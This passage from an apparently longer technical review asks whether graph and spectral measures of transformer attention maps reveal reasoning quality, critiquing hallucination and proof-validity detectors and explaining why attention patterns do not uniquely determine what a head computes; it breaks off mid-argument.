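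If the shape of attention tracks reasoning, a few numbers describing that shape could be used to flag bad reasoning without working out what each head does. Most of the evidence comes from detectors, some of which work well. It is hard to tell whether they work because attention reflects the quality of the reasoning or because the good and bad examples differ in some simpler way.

### Machine-written text and grammar

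The earliest work on attention graphs was about distinguishing machine-written texts from human ones, not about reasoning. Kushnareva and colleagues cut each text to 128 tokens, passed it through BERT, and trained a linear classifier on the clusters, loops and template distances of the attention graphs. The classifier correctly labeled 87.7% of web texts, 63.6% of news articles and 61.1% of product reviews. A BERT model retrained for the task did about equally well (88.7%, 62.9% and 60.1%), while a classifier based on word and phrase frequencies got 68.1%, 56.9% and 54.2%.

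The total length of the cluster bars alone distinguished human from machine writing on the web texts with 82% accuracy. More of the attention fell on the links of the spanning tree in human texts than in machine-written ones, where it was spread more evenly. So the shape of attention can sometimes reveal whether a human or a machine wrote a text, which will matter for the proofs below.

Kushnareva and colleagues also found that their features were sensitive to sentence length and to the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure, but did much worse than the ordinary outputs of the same heads on most tasks about meaning. This makes the features less promising as a measure of reasoning, because whether one step follows from another usually depends on what the steps mean.

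In *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022), Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues used similar features to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They scored their classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. On English sentences from sources outside the training data, a classifier that used the attention features of an off-the-shelf BERT scored 0.420, compared with 0.082 for one that used the model's standard summary of the sentence. When BERT had already learned the task, the features raised the score only from 0.536 to 0.565. For a Swedish model that had learned the task, they lowered the score from 0.500 to 0.478.

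In another test, they compared the attention graphs of sentence pairs such as "Cheryl had trained Tara" and "Cheryl had murmured Tara". Their method picked the grammatical sentence about as reliably as people do. Since the two sentences in each pair are almost identical, length, topic and style can explain very little of this result. A comparable test for reasoning would use two arguments that differ in a single step.

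More recent work casts doubt on whether topology is needed for judging grammar. AlMarri compared the cluster barcode with four simple statistics for each head: how evenly tokens spread their attention, how much they attend to themselves, how large their largest weight is, and how much the weights differ in the two directions. On sentences from new sources, the barcode scored 0.438, the simple statistics 0.508, and BERT itself 0.545. The barcode showed no advantage over the simple statistics, though its lower score could, just barely, be due to chance. AlMarri tested only clusters, while Cherniavskii and colleagues also used loops and directed links, but their results for clusters alone were similar. With a BERT trained on the task, the average bar length raised the score on new sources only from 0.536 to 0.542.

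### Hallucinations and bottlenecks

Later researchers applied these methods to larger language models and to hallucinations. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, hypothesised that hallucinations come from bottlenecks that disturb the flow of information. They had three models answer questions from six datasets, used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers, and counted wrong answers as hallucinations. Their detector, LapEigvals, takes the largest eigenvalues of a graph Laplacian for every attention head and feeds them to a simple classifier.

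The detector reached an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.89, and it outperformed the other attention-based methods tested in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, it scored 0.889, compared with 0.843 for a detector using the eigenvalues of the raw attention patterns. Detectors that used all layers did better than those restricted to the best single layer, so the signal isn't confined to one layer.

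But these eigenvalues don't measure bottlenecks. Unlike Noël's Laplacian, this one keeps the direction of the links, so with a causal mask all the entries above the diagonal are zero. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are the numbers on its diagonal. Each one is the average attention a single token receives minus the attention it gives to itself. For the four-token example in the previous section, the eigenvalues are −0.525, 0, 0.25 and 0. Two graphs with the same values for every token get the same score, even if only one has a bottleneck. The results therefore show that the most-attended tokens in each head help to predict wrong answers. This is useful, but it is little evidence of how information flows through the graph.

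The detector's performance also depends on the kind of question. When Binkowski and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUROC fell about as much as the AUROC of the simpler attention features. Every method transferred poorly to and from TruthfulQA, a small dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### Heads that copy from the prompt

Bazarova and colleagues' detector, TOHA, uses only a few heads. It scores them with MTop-Div, the measure of how loosely a response is attached to its prompt. To choose the heads, the researchers took a small set of labelled answers, normally 100, and ranked the heads by how much higher this measure was for hallucinated answers than for supported ones. Using 50 answers gave similar results. TOHA keeps at most ten heads and averages their scores. Its AUROC varied a lot between tasks.

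| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Questions with long answers (MS MARCO) | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.67 | – | – |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | – | – |

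The detector works well for questions about a given text and poorly for summaries. It was usually the best of the nine methods compared, but maximum entropy, a basic measure of how uncertain the model was about its words, did better for Mistral on XSum (0.71) and for Qwen on CoQA (0.85).

Many of the selected heads are among the 25 in their model that copy most strongly from earlier text. Such heads tend to attend to the first token when there is nothing to copy, and Bazarova and colleagues found that this happened more in hallucinated answers. They then tried a version that uses only the four strongest copying heads and needs no labelled answers. It scored nearly as well as the full method on Llama-2-7B (0.89 on CoQA and 0.62 on MS MARCO) but clearly worse on Mistral-7B (0.77 and 0.66).

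This suggests that if a model has the answer in its prompt, certain heads should retrieve it, and if they don't, the model may be making something up. The selected heads' higher MTop-Div for hallucinations doesn't quite fit this explanation, because the first token is part of the prompt and strong attention to it lowers MTop-Div. Both can be true if these heads attend to the first token less strongly than they attend to a word they are copying.

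The explanation concerns a few heads with a recognisable function, much like the retrieval heads that other researchers found by tracking copied tokens. It doesn't support the idea that the whole graph reflects good reasoning. Bazarova and colleagues tested a similar idea by replacing MTop-Div with the length of the spanning tree of the entire graph, including the prompt. On MS MARCO, the AUROC fell to 0.38 for one model and 0.37 for the other. Values below 0.5 mean that hallucinated answers tended to have better-connected graphs.

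### Loops across layers

Samaga and colleagues follow loops in the attention graph from layer to layer. They tested their detector, HalluZig, on passages in which people had marked the hallucinations. On a set of Wikipedia-style passages, it had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83 with three models, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for an earlier attention score. These are the best of several runs, but the averages over five runs were about 0.79, still clearly better than the earlier score.

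The results on questions are less stable. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, the best run had an AUROC of 0.73, but the average was 0.66. Samaga and colleagues reran LapEigvals on the same model and dataset and got 0.589, although Binkowski and colleagues had reported 0.829. They attribute the difference mainly to the grading, which in their case left far more answers in one class than the other, and partly to different settings for generating answers. Since changes in grading and generation settings can shift the same detector's AUROC by 0.24, differences of a few hundredths between detectors mean little.

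Two further results seem to support a common signature of hallucination. A classifier trained on graphs from Vicuna-7B and tested on Llama-3-8B beat the earlier attention score by 3%, and one trained on Llama-3-8B and tested on Vicuna-7B beat it by 7%. Using graphs from only the first 70% of the layers, a classifier still reached over 98% of the final F1 score, which Samaga and colleagues take as a sign that hallucination begins well before the last layers.

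The second result is weaker than it looks. The reported percentages imply a test set of 92 passages, with 56 in the larger class. Labeling every passage as the larger class would yield an F1 of about 0.76, while the full method gets 0.80 to 0.82. An F1 close to the full method's therefore requires little signal. AUROC would have been a better measure, because giving every passage the same label would score only 0.5.

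A more basic problem with treating HalluZig as evidence of faulty reasoning is that it works about as well with attention from models that didn't write the text. Samaga and colleagues computed attention graphs for Llama-2-7B, which had written a set of summaries, and for two other models that only read them. The AUROC was 0.734 for Llama-2-7B, 0.729 for Llama-2-13B and 0.745 for Mistral-7B. If the loops came from the process that led to the hallucination, Llama-2-7B's attention should have been more informative than that of the other two models. It wasn't, so whatever the detector picks up seems to be available from the text. A model's attention may register a mismatch between a summary and its source as it reads, but that wouldn't show how the mistake was made.

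### Valid and invalid proofs

Most of these tasks test whether a model recalls facts or sticks to a source. Noël's study of mathematical proofs tests the hypothesis more directly. The problems come from the MiniF2F benchmark, and Lean's compiler checks whether a proof is correct. Of the 454 proofs, people wrote the 154 valid ones and language models wrote the 300 that Lean rejected.

For each of the seven models, Noël computed the Fiedler value and the other spectral measures at every layer. The detector uses one measure at one layer, and classifies a proof as valid or invalid by whether the measure is above or below a threshold. For each model, the table gives the measure with the largest separation between valid and invalid proofs, counting layers from 0. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. For the last column, Noël repeatedly chose the measure,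 layer and threshold using one part of the proofs and tested them on the rest (nested cross-validation).

| Model | Best measure and layer | Cohen's d | Accuracy in nested cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Fiedler value, 0 | 3.02 | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HFER, 11 | 2.97 | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HFER, 30 | 3.00 | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Spectral entropy, 0 | 2.93 | 83.5% |
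| Qwen2.5-7B | HFER, 26 | 2.43 | 85.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness, 25 | 3.30 | 84.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Smoothness, 26 | 2.09 | 83.9% |

These are very large differences. If both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 3 means that a random valid proof scores better than a random invalid one about 98% of the time. When Noël tuned the threshold on all the proofs, accuracy rose as high as 95.6%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, valid and invalid proofs differed significantly on 156 of 160 combinations of measure and layer, after a correction for the number of tests. Noël takes this as evidence for a widespread phenomenon. This result would also be expected if the two groups of texts simply looked very different, since almost any measurement would then differ between them.

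Only HFER fits Noël's description of the signature as universal, with effects in the same direction for every architecture. It was lower for valid proofs wherever it appears among the strongest results. In Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs had lower spectral entropy at layer 25 but higher at layer 27. Smoothness was lower for valid proofs in the middle layers of the Llama models, but higher in the late layers of Phi and Mistral. The threshold for Llama-3.1-8B also didn't carry over to three other models, where its accuracy was 49% to 52%.

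The explanation for Mistral is also doubtful. Noël argues that smoothness works best for Mistral because its tokens can attend only to a sliding window of 4,096 tokens. But typical proofs in this dataset have fewer than 1,000 tokens, so the window covers the whole text and could affect the result only through training. Smoothness is also the best measure for Phi, which has no such window.

The results by difficulty fit the hypothesis less well. The detector was right about all 12 olympiad problems, and Noël writes on that basis that the signature appears more pronounced for complex reasoning. But when Noël grouped the proofs by their number of steps, the separation was smaller for proofs with more steps.

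| Steps in the proof | Proofs | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 6.69 |
| 2–3 | 69 | 3.29 |
| 4–6 | 72 | 2.09 |
| 7 or more | 206 | 1.31 |

The effect is largest for one-step proofs (d = 6.69), which contain hardly any reasoning to detect. It is smaller for longer proofs, perhaps partly because a long invalid proof may contain many correct steps and only one mistake. Even so, such a large effect for one-step proofs suggests that the valid and invalid ones differ in some obvious way.

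### Labels that depend on the detector

The table of effect sizes uses labels that Noël revised. Lean can reject a sound proof for technical reasons, such as a missing library or a timeout. In one case, the proof that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11 consisted of a single correct command, but Lean ran out of time. Noël found such cases among the proofs that the detector classified as valid but Lean rejected, and relabelled 33 to 51 of them as valid, depending on the model. On this basis, Noël argues that attention tracks "Platonic validity", or logical coherence, rather than whether Lean accepts the proof.

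Correcting wrong labels is reasonable, but the procedure Noël describes favours the detector because it reviews rejected proofs that the detector had called valid. Relabelling these as valid can only raise the detector's accuracy. A neutral correction would also review the rejected proofs that the detector had called invalid, since finding sound ones there would lower its accuracy. The number of valid proofs also ranges from 187 to 205 depending on the model, so some proofs are labelled valid for one model and invalid for another, even though a proof's validity can't depend on which model is used.

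Two people audited 51 of the relabelled proofs, with good agreement between them. They classed 37.3% as valid apart from minor structural issues, 27.5% as failing because of the environment or missing imports, 13.7% as timeouts, and 7.8% as having syntax or version problems. Some proofs in the last three groups may also be sound. But the remaining 13.7% were incomplete proofs that contained an admission of failure, and there is no good reason to count these as valid.

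The labels may also explain why accuracy is so much lower in cross-validation. If the groups are bell-shaped and d is 3, one threshold should sort about 93% of the proofs correctly. Noël attributes the gap to the need to calibrate the threshold, but each round of cross-validation had hundreds of proofs for this, and Noël recommends only about 50. The relabelled proofs make up 7% to 11% of the dataset, which is about the size of the gap for several models and is what we would expect if the cross-validation had used the original labels. Noël doesn't specify which labels it used, so this is a guess. If it's correct, the accuracy of 83% to 86% should be compared with the 66% achieved by calling every proof invalid under the original labels, not the 57% achieved by doing so under the revised ones.

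### Controls for authorship

Validity and authorship coincide in the original labels, so a detector of human authorship would do very well on this dataset. Noël ran two controls for this.

One test uses only proofs that models wrote. Noël compared 16 of the relabelled proofs with 16 randomly chosen proofs that had real logical errors. The Fiedler value at the last layer separated the two groups with a d of 1.30, while the other measures showed no significant difference. Noël calls this suggestive but not definitive because the sample is small. A bigger problem is that Noël had noticed the relabelled proofs because their attention graphs looked like those of valid proofs. Comparing them with randomly chosen wrong proofs will tend to show a difference even if validity has nothing to do with it.

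The other control is much better. Noël took valid human proofs and made 40 corrupted versions by deleting steps or inserting the wrong lemma. Llama-3.2-1B read both kinds. All four measures changed significantly, both at layer 6 and at the last layer, with d between 0.90 and 1.17. At the last layer, HFER rose from 0.331 to 0.378 and the Fiedler value fell from 0.547 to 0.530. Human style can't explain these changes because the author is the same, and they are the study's strongest support for the claim that attention responds to broken logic.

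The size of the effect also gives a rough idea of how much authorship might matter. In the main dataset, HFER at the same layer of the same model was 0.332 for valid proofs and 0.450 for invalid ones. Corrupting a human proof shifted HFER by about 40% of that difference, and spectral entropy by about 49% of its own difference. The rest could come from authorship, or from the models' proofs having worse errors than the corrupted ones.

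This control still changes more than the logic. Deleting a step makes a proof shorter, and a wrong lemma puts unexpected words into the text. Noël tested only one model, and compared the 40 corrupted proofs with all 154 valid ones instead of pairing each with its own original. It would help to know whether the same corruptions have as strong an effect on a simple measure of predictability, such as the probability the model gives to the text. If they do, the attention graph may just reflect how unexpected the words are.

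Noël reports that accuracy with the revised labels stayed between 91% and 98% in five groups of proofs sorted by length, from under 50 tokens to over 400, so length probably doesn't explain the whole result. But Noël doesn't give the share of valid proofs in each group, and high accuracy is easy to reach in a group that is mostly valid or mostly invalid.

### What the first layer can know

In the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, where attention depends only on the tokens and their positions, the Fiedler value averages 0.536 for valid proofs and 0.412 for invalid ones. A head in this layer can give a high weight to a certain pair of tokens at a certain distance, but it can't compare one line of a proof with the line before. The difference must therefore come from which tokens the proofs contain and where. Noël doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from how transformers work.

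Three other models show a similar pattern. In both of the larger Llama models, HFER in the first layer has a d of 2.88, close to the best values for any measure and layer, which are 2.97 and 3.00. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best measure is spectral entropy in the first layer. The argument is a little weaker in these cases because both measures also use hidden states, which may already include the first layer's output. But one layer is very little computation for checking a proof. In four of the seven models, then, the difference is already at or near its largest before any multi-step reasoning could have taken place.

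Later layers might still add information about validity. One could test this by comparing proofs with similar values in the first layer and checking whether a late layer still separates the valid ones from the invalid ones. Noël reports correlations between the measures within a layer, but not between early and late layers. If corrupting the proofs changed the first layer's values as much as the last layer's, the effect would have little to do with logic, but Noël gives those results only for layer 6 and the last layer.

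### Informal mathematics and proof search

Noël also tested Llama-3.2-1B on 227 ordinary-language solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. The separation was much smaller, with a d of 0.78, which corresponds to ranking a random correct solution above a random wrong one about 71% of the time. On all 227 solutions, a threshold gave an accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 76.6% for always guessing the more common class. On a balanced set of 106, its accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

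The best measure here was the Fiedler value at layer 14 of 16, so the objection about the first layer doesn't apply. This modest effect is probably a better estimate of what attention reveals about reasoning than the d of 3 for formal proofs. Noël's explanation for the difference is that invalid steps in Lean often break the local syntax, while informal mistakes tend to remain grammatical. If so, part of the large effect for Lean proofs comes from bad syntax rather than bad logic.

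The most practical test is proof search. Noël had Llama-3.1-8B produce 16 attempts at each problem and used different scores to pick one.

| Method for choosing the proof | Problems solved | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.4% | – |
| Log-probability | 29.8% | 0.979 |
| Token entropy | 30.4% | 0.971 |
| HFER | 34.2% | 0.962 |
| HFER and log-probability combined | 37.1% | 0.988 |

Log-probability is a standard score that measures how likely the text of a proof is under the model. It ignores the shape of attention, yet it had a higher AUROC than HFER at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. This is a serious problem for using the large effect sizes as evidence that the shape of attention tracks reasoning.

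HFER was nevertheless better than log-probability at choosing among the 16 attempts, by 4.4 percentage points. With Phi-3.5-mini, it was better by 6.6 points (37.8% compared with 31.2%). Noël suggests that HFER detects confident mistakes, which are fluent but incoherent, and that log-probability doesn't. Since the same model wrote all the attempts, authorship can't explain the gain. The improvement from combining the two scores also suggests that HFER contains some information that log-probability lacks. But the gain is fairly small. On the full benchmark of 488 problems, 4.4 points would be about 21 problems, and Noël gives no margin of error. HFER also depends on both hidden states and attention, so it isn't clear that the extra information comes from the shape of the attention graph.

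In the abstract, Noël makes two claims that the rest of the paper doesn't support. One is that the method reaches 98% of the AUROC of a fully supervised detector without labels. The 98% figure comes from a version calibrated on 50 labelled proofs, which had an AUROC of 0.962, compared with 0.981 for the supervised detector. Without labels, the method's AUROC was 0.923, or 94% of the supervised score.

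The other claim is that a causal ablation traces the signature to induction heads, but the version published at ICML, a major machine learning conference, describes no such experiment. Its ablation studies vary the threshold, the way of combining heads and the type of Laplacian, but don't remove or alter any heads in the model. Noël calls the method correlational in the limitations section and leaves why the signature emerges to future work.

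## What an attention pattern leaves undetermined

Heatmaps, circuits and graph measures all start from attention patterns, but a pattern doesn't fully determine what a head computes, because the same pattern can occur with very different outputs. Different patterns can also produce the same output. Summaries of a pattern's shape determine even less, because they drop some of its information.

### Different patterns with the same output

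Suppose three tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A head that attends to them with weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 outputs (0.8, 0.2), and so does a head with weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. A heatmap would highlight the first token in one case and the second in the other, but the output is the same because those two tokens have the same value vector.

The value vectors don't have to be identical for this to happen. Brunner and colleagues worked out when such alternatives must exist. Let $a$ be one row of the pattern and $V$ the table of the $n$ tokens' value vectors, each of length $d_v$. Adding a change $\delta$ to the row keeps the output the same and leaves a valid row of attention weights if

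$$\delta V=0,\qquad \sum_i\delta_i=0,\qquad a_i+\delta_i\ge 0\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The first two conditions are $d_v+1$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns, so they have infinitely many solutions whenever $n>d_v+1$. Solutions close enough to the original row also meet the third condition, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so alternatives always exist for texts of 66 tokens or more. In a text of 512 tokens, each row can vary in at least 447 independent directions. With a causal mask, $n$ is the number of tokens up to and including the current one, so the early rows may have no alternatives.

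The alternative patterns can be very close to the original. Most changes take weight from many tokens at once, which leaves little room for change if one token already has nearly all the weight. Copying heads often attend this sharply when they find a match, which may be one reason researchers have had more success explaining their patterns.

Brunner and colleagues also proposed a way to remove the part of the pattern that has no effect. They subtract from each row its projection onto the changes with $\delta V=0$, and call the result effective attention. In the example, both rows become (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). They compared raw and effective attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical up to 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the passages got longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaks at the marker that separates sentences, and this peak disappeared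 in effective attention. We would expect this of an attention sink with a value vector close to zero.

Effective attention weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1. Naim and Asher see this as a defect that their own version corrects, but Brunner and colleagues think the signs may be informative. Computing effective attention requires the value vectors, so a plot of the attention pattern isn't enough to determine it.

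Brunner and colleagues' proof treats any valid row as a possible alternative, but a head also has to be able to produce that row from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that this rules out many alternatives. If the keys have length $d_k$, the table of scores before softmax has rank at most $d_k$, so all its rows are combinations of at most $d_k$ rows. A head with keys of length 64 therefore can't produce most of the possible patterns for a text of 512 tokens. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are closer to being unique than the proof suggests, but still aren't reliably unique.

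They also built models in which the value vectors are as long as the token vectors (512 entries in a standard transformer). This makes the weights unique for texts of up to that many tokens, and it didn't reduce performance on ten text classification datasets. So models can use attention without this ambiguity.

Adding up the outputs of a layer's heads creates a further ambiguity. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) points out that infinitely many combinations of head outputs give the same sum, and that later layers receive only the sum. A researcher can still record each head's output before the addition.

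### Matching brackets with very different patterns

A whole model has more freedom than a single head, because its later parts can adapt to a different head output. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied this with strings of several types of brackets. Every bracket must be closed by one of the same type in the right order, so [()] is allowed but ([)] isn't. Such strings form a Dyck language, and the study limited how deeply the brackets could be nested.

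To predict a closing bracket, a model needs to identify the type of the last bracket still open. The textbook method is to keep a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top of a list and removing it when its closing bracket appears. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that attend to the last open bracket, which looked like evidence that the models used a stack.

Wen and colleagues proved that a model can solve the task without such a pattern. They considered transformers with two layers, where the first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. For the model to be right on strings of any length, the two brackets of a matched pair must cancel out in the second layer's attention:

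$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\,v_{\text{open}}+e^{s_{\text{close}}}\,v_{\text{close}}=0.$$

Here $s$ is the score that a bracket gets from the current token before softmax, so $e^{s}$ is proportional to the bracket's attention weight. The vector $v$ is the bracket's value vector after subtracting the average of its entries. If the head attends twice as much to the opening bracket as to the closing one, the closing bracket's $v$ has to point in the opposite direction to the opening bracket's and be twice as long.

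The pairs must cancel because inserting copies of a matched pair into a string doesn't change which bracket has to be closed next. If they didn't cancel, the combined effect of enough copies would outweigh the effect of that bracket.

This condition fixes the ratio between the weights of matching brackets but allows many different attention patterns. Even a head that attends equally to every token can meet it. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with such uniform attention were over 99% accurate.

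Wen and colleagues also trained ordinary small models, with two layers of one head each, on strings with two types of bracket. All of them predicted at least 97% of the final closing brackets correctly, but most didn't have a stack-like attention pattern. To compare models from 40 random starts, the researchers summed the squared differences between two models' attention weights on a string of 16 brackets. The sum averaged 2.20 for models with information about position and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

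The patterns may be less arbitrary than these numbers suggest. The random patterns spread attention thinly, so they differ only a little in each row. Two heads whose patterns match except at one token, where each attends entirely to a different bracket, already differ by 2. An average of 2.20 therefore doesn't show that the models' patterns differ throughout the string.

When Wen and colleagues restricted the first layer to type and depth, as in their proof, the average difference fell to 0.24. The theory allows such models many different attention patterns, but the patterns differed little when only the random initialization varied. Changing the learning rate or how the first layer encoded the brackets still produced clearly different patterns.

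The condition on matched pairs was more useful than the appearance of the attention pattern. Models that came closer to meeting the condition did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those used in training. Adding a training objective that encouraged the condition also improved their accuracy. The condition involves value vectors, so it can't be checked from the attention patterns alone.

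A tidy pattern can also be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy strings of brackets, which it did with over 96% accuracy. One of its layers attended to closing brackets and another to brackets of a particular type. Neither pattern helps with copying, which the model can do without attention by passing each token along the residual stream.

### How much of this freedom matters

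One could object that the model computed one particular pattern. A trained model's attention weights are fixed for a given text, and researchers can record them directly instead of inferring them from the output. The alternative weights are ones the model could have used but didn't.

This reply is correct, but not every difference between the recorded weights is meaningful. In the opening example, swapping the weights on the first and second tokens doesn't change the output, so it would be misleading to say that the head relied on the first token rather than the second.

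The same difference can matter for another text. If the first token's value vector were (0, 1), the two rows would give (0.1, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.3). *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) contains a general proof of this kind for the sum of several heads' outputs. Heads with different query-key matrices can't imitate or cancel each other on all inputs, even if one observes only a single number at the last token. The proof varies a parameter $t$ in three-token inputs, which makes part of each head's output follow the curve

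$$p_s(t)=\frac{e^{st}}{2+e^{st}},$$

where $s$ depends on the head's query-key matrix. No weighted sum of such curves with different values of $s$ is zero for every $t$, so each matrix leaves its own trace. Observing a head on many inputs can therefore settle much that a single text leaves open. This doesn't carry over to a whole model's predictions, because an MLP can compensate for different attention, as it does in the bracket models.

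Training can also favour one pattern over equally good alternatives. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a task in which the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions. In the simplest solution, each head attends to its own group. Two heads could also both attend to the same two positions, one splitting its attention in proportions $a$ and $1-a$ and the other in proportions $b$ and $1-b$. If $a\neq b$, other parts of the model can undo the mixing. Training consistently produced the solution in which each head attends to its own group.

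The bracket models show that training doesn't always produce the same attention pattern, so how much the pattern varies between trained models depends on the task and the architecture.

### One pattern with different outputs

Even a unique pattern wouldn't determine what a head computes. GPT-2's name movers and negative name movers attend to the same name, but one group raises that name's score and the other lowers it. Similarly, Wen and colleagues prove that two networks that compute different functions can share any single weight matrix, so inspecting one matrix alone can't reveal the function.

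One remedy is to measure the length of what each token contributes,

$$\left\|A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j\right\|,$$

in place of the attention weight $A_{ij}$ alone. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed analysing transformers with vector norms in 2020, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. In the worked example at the start, the first token received 66.5% of the attention. Leaving out the output matrix, its weighted value vector makes up only 8% of the total length of the three contributions, compared with 59% for the second token.

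The length of a contribution still doesn't reveal its content. In the bracket models, an opening and a closing bracket can both make long contributions that cancel exactly. A measure based on length would rank both brackets as important, although together they have no effect. Length also can't show whether later parts of the model use the head's output.

Knowing what information is stored at a token is also not enough to determine what a head passes on, because the value matrix may discard that information. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) examines massive activations, a few coordinates of a model's internal vectors that take extremely large values. It measures how much of each coordinate lies in directions that have almost no effect on a given matrix's output, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For the value matrix, the medians were between 0.69 and 0.74. A head can therefore attend strongly to a token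 but pass on little of the largest coordinates in its vector.

### What summaries of the shape drop

These ambiguities also affect measures of the attention graph. If a head's tokens all have the same value vector, its output is the same whether every token attends to the first token or each attends to the previous token. But in a long text, the first pattern has a much higher Fiedler value, so the graph can go from well connected to almost disconnected without changing the head's output.

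The reverse can also happen, because most shape measures don't depend on which token gets which weight. Suppose the second of three tokens attends equally to the first token and itself, and the third token has one of the two rows from the opening example. The averaged weights are then as follows.

| Row of the third token | Link 1–2 | Link 1–3 | Link 2–3 | Merge values | Fiedler value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
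| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.39 |
| (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.39 |

Exchanging the first two tokens turns one graph into the other, so both graphs have the same merge values and Fiedler value. But with value vectors of (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), the outputs at the third token are (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.6, 0.2). If the first token belonged to the lemma that a proof step needs and the second to an irrelevant lemma, attending to the wrong one would change neither measure.

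Some detectors keep a little more information about the tokens. Bazarova and colleagues' measure separates the prompt from the response but doesn't distinguish the tokens within each. Binkowski and colleagues calculate a separate value for each token, but then sort the values by size and keep only the largest, so the classifier's input doesn't include which tokens they came from.

### Reversing the direction of attention

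Averaging a pattern with its transpose can also hide which token attends to which. AlMarri gives an example with three tokens. Start with a head that gives every token a weight of 1/3, and add

$$K=\varepsilon\begin{pmatrix}0&1&-1\\-1&0&1\\1&-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0<\varepsilon<\tfrac13.$$

Each row of $K$ sums to 0, so the rows of the new pattern still sum to 1. If $\varepsilon=0.3$, token 1 gives 0.63 of its attention to token 2, token 2 gives the same share to token 3, and token 3 to token 1. Subtracting $K$ instead reverses the direction of this cycle.

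$K$ adds weight in one direction and takes the same amount away in the other, so the averaged weights stay at 1/3 and all merge values stay at 2/3, whether attention is even or runs either way around the circle. A simple measure of asymmetry, the average difference between the weights in the two directions, rises from 0 to $4\varepsilon/3$. This measure is one of the four simple statistics that AlMarri compared with the cluster barcode, but the example doesn't show that direction explains why those statistics scored higher.

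*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) proves a more general result. The paper divides each attention weight by the square root of the total attention that the attended token receives, and calls the resulting table $M$. Transposing $M$ reverses all its links. A measure is orientation-blind if it has the same value for $M$ and $M^{\top}$. The paper proves that this is true of every measure that depends only on the singular values of $M$ (numbers that describe how strongly a matrix stretches vectors), or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, $(M+M^{\top})/2$.

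The proof is short. Put $M$ and its transpose into a larger matrix,

$$H(M)=\begin{pmatrix}0&M\\M^{\top}&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $M$ are the absolute values of the eigenvalues of $H(M)$. Swapping the two halves of its rows and the two halves of its columns turns $H(M)$ into $H(M^{\top})$. This only renumbers the rows and columns, so the eigenvalues stay the same, and $M$ and $M^{\top}$ therefore have the same singular values. They also have the same symmetric part, by definition.

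In the simplest example, the only nonzero entry of $M$ is a 1, for the second token's attention to the first. (In a real head, each row would sum to 1.) In the transpose, the first token attends to the second instead. Both matrices have singular values 1 and 0.

These measures can still respond to how one-sided the links are. Singular values depend partly on the asymmetry of $M$, and Dahlem and colleagues define a separate measure for it,

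$$G=\frac{\|M-M^{\top}\|}{2\,\|M\|},$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. $G$ is 0 if attention is equal in both directions and grows as it becomes more one-sided. But it is also the same for $M$ and its transpose, so it measures the amount of asymmetry without revealing the direction.

The argument about the symmetric part also applies to averaged attention weights, and so to Noël's Fiedler value and AlMarri's merge values. Binkowski and colleagues' detector, as they describe it, keeps the links' direction, although Dahlem and colleagues count it among the orientation-blind methods on the grounds that it uses a symmetrised graph. For a pattern with the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4), the detector's formula gives the eigenvalues −0.2 and 0. For the transpose, it gives 0 and 0.1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the detector as Binkowski and colleagues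 define it. Nor does it cover Bazarova and colleagues' measure, as Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the causal mask changes

The theorem is less of a limitation for models that generate text than it seems. Since a causal mask allows attention in only one direction between any two tokens, the averaged table $W$ determines the original pattern $A$, a conclusion that Dahlem and colleagues don't draw:

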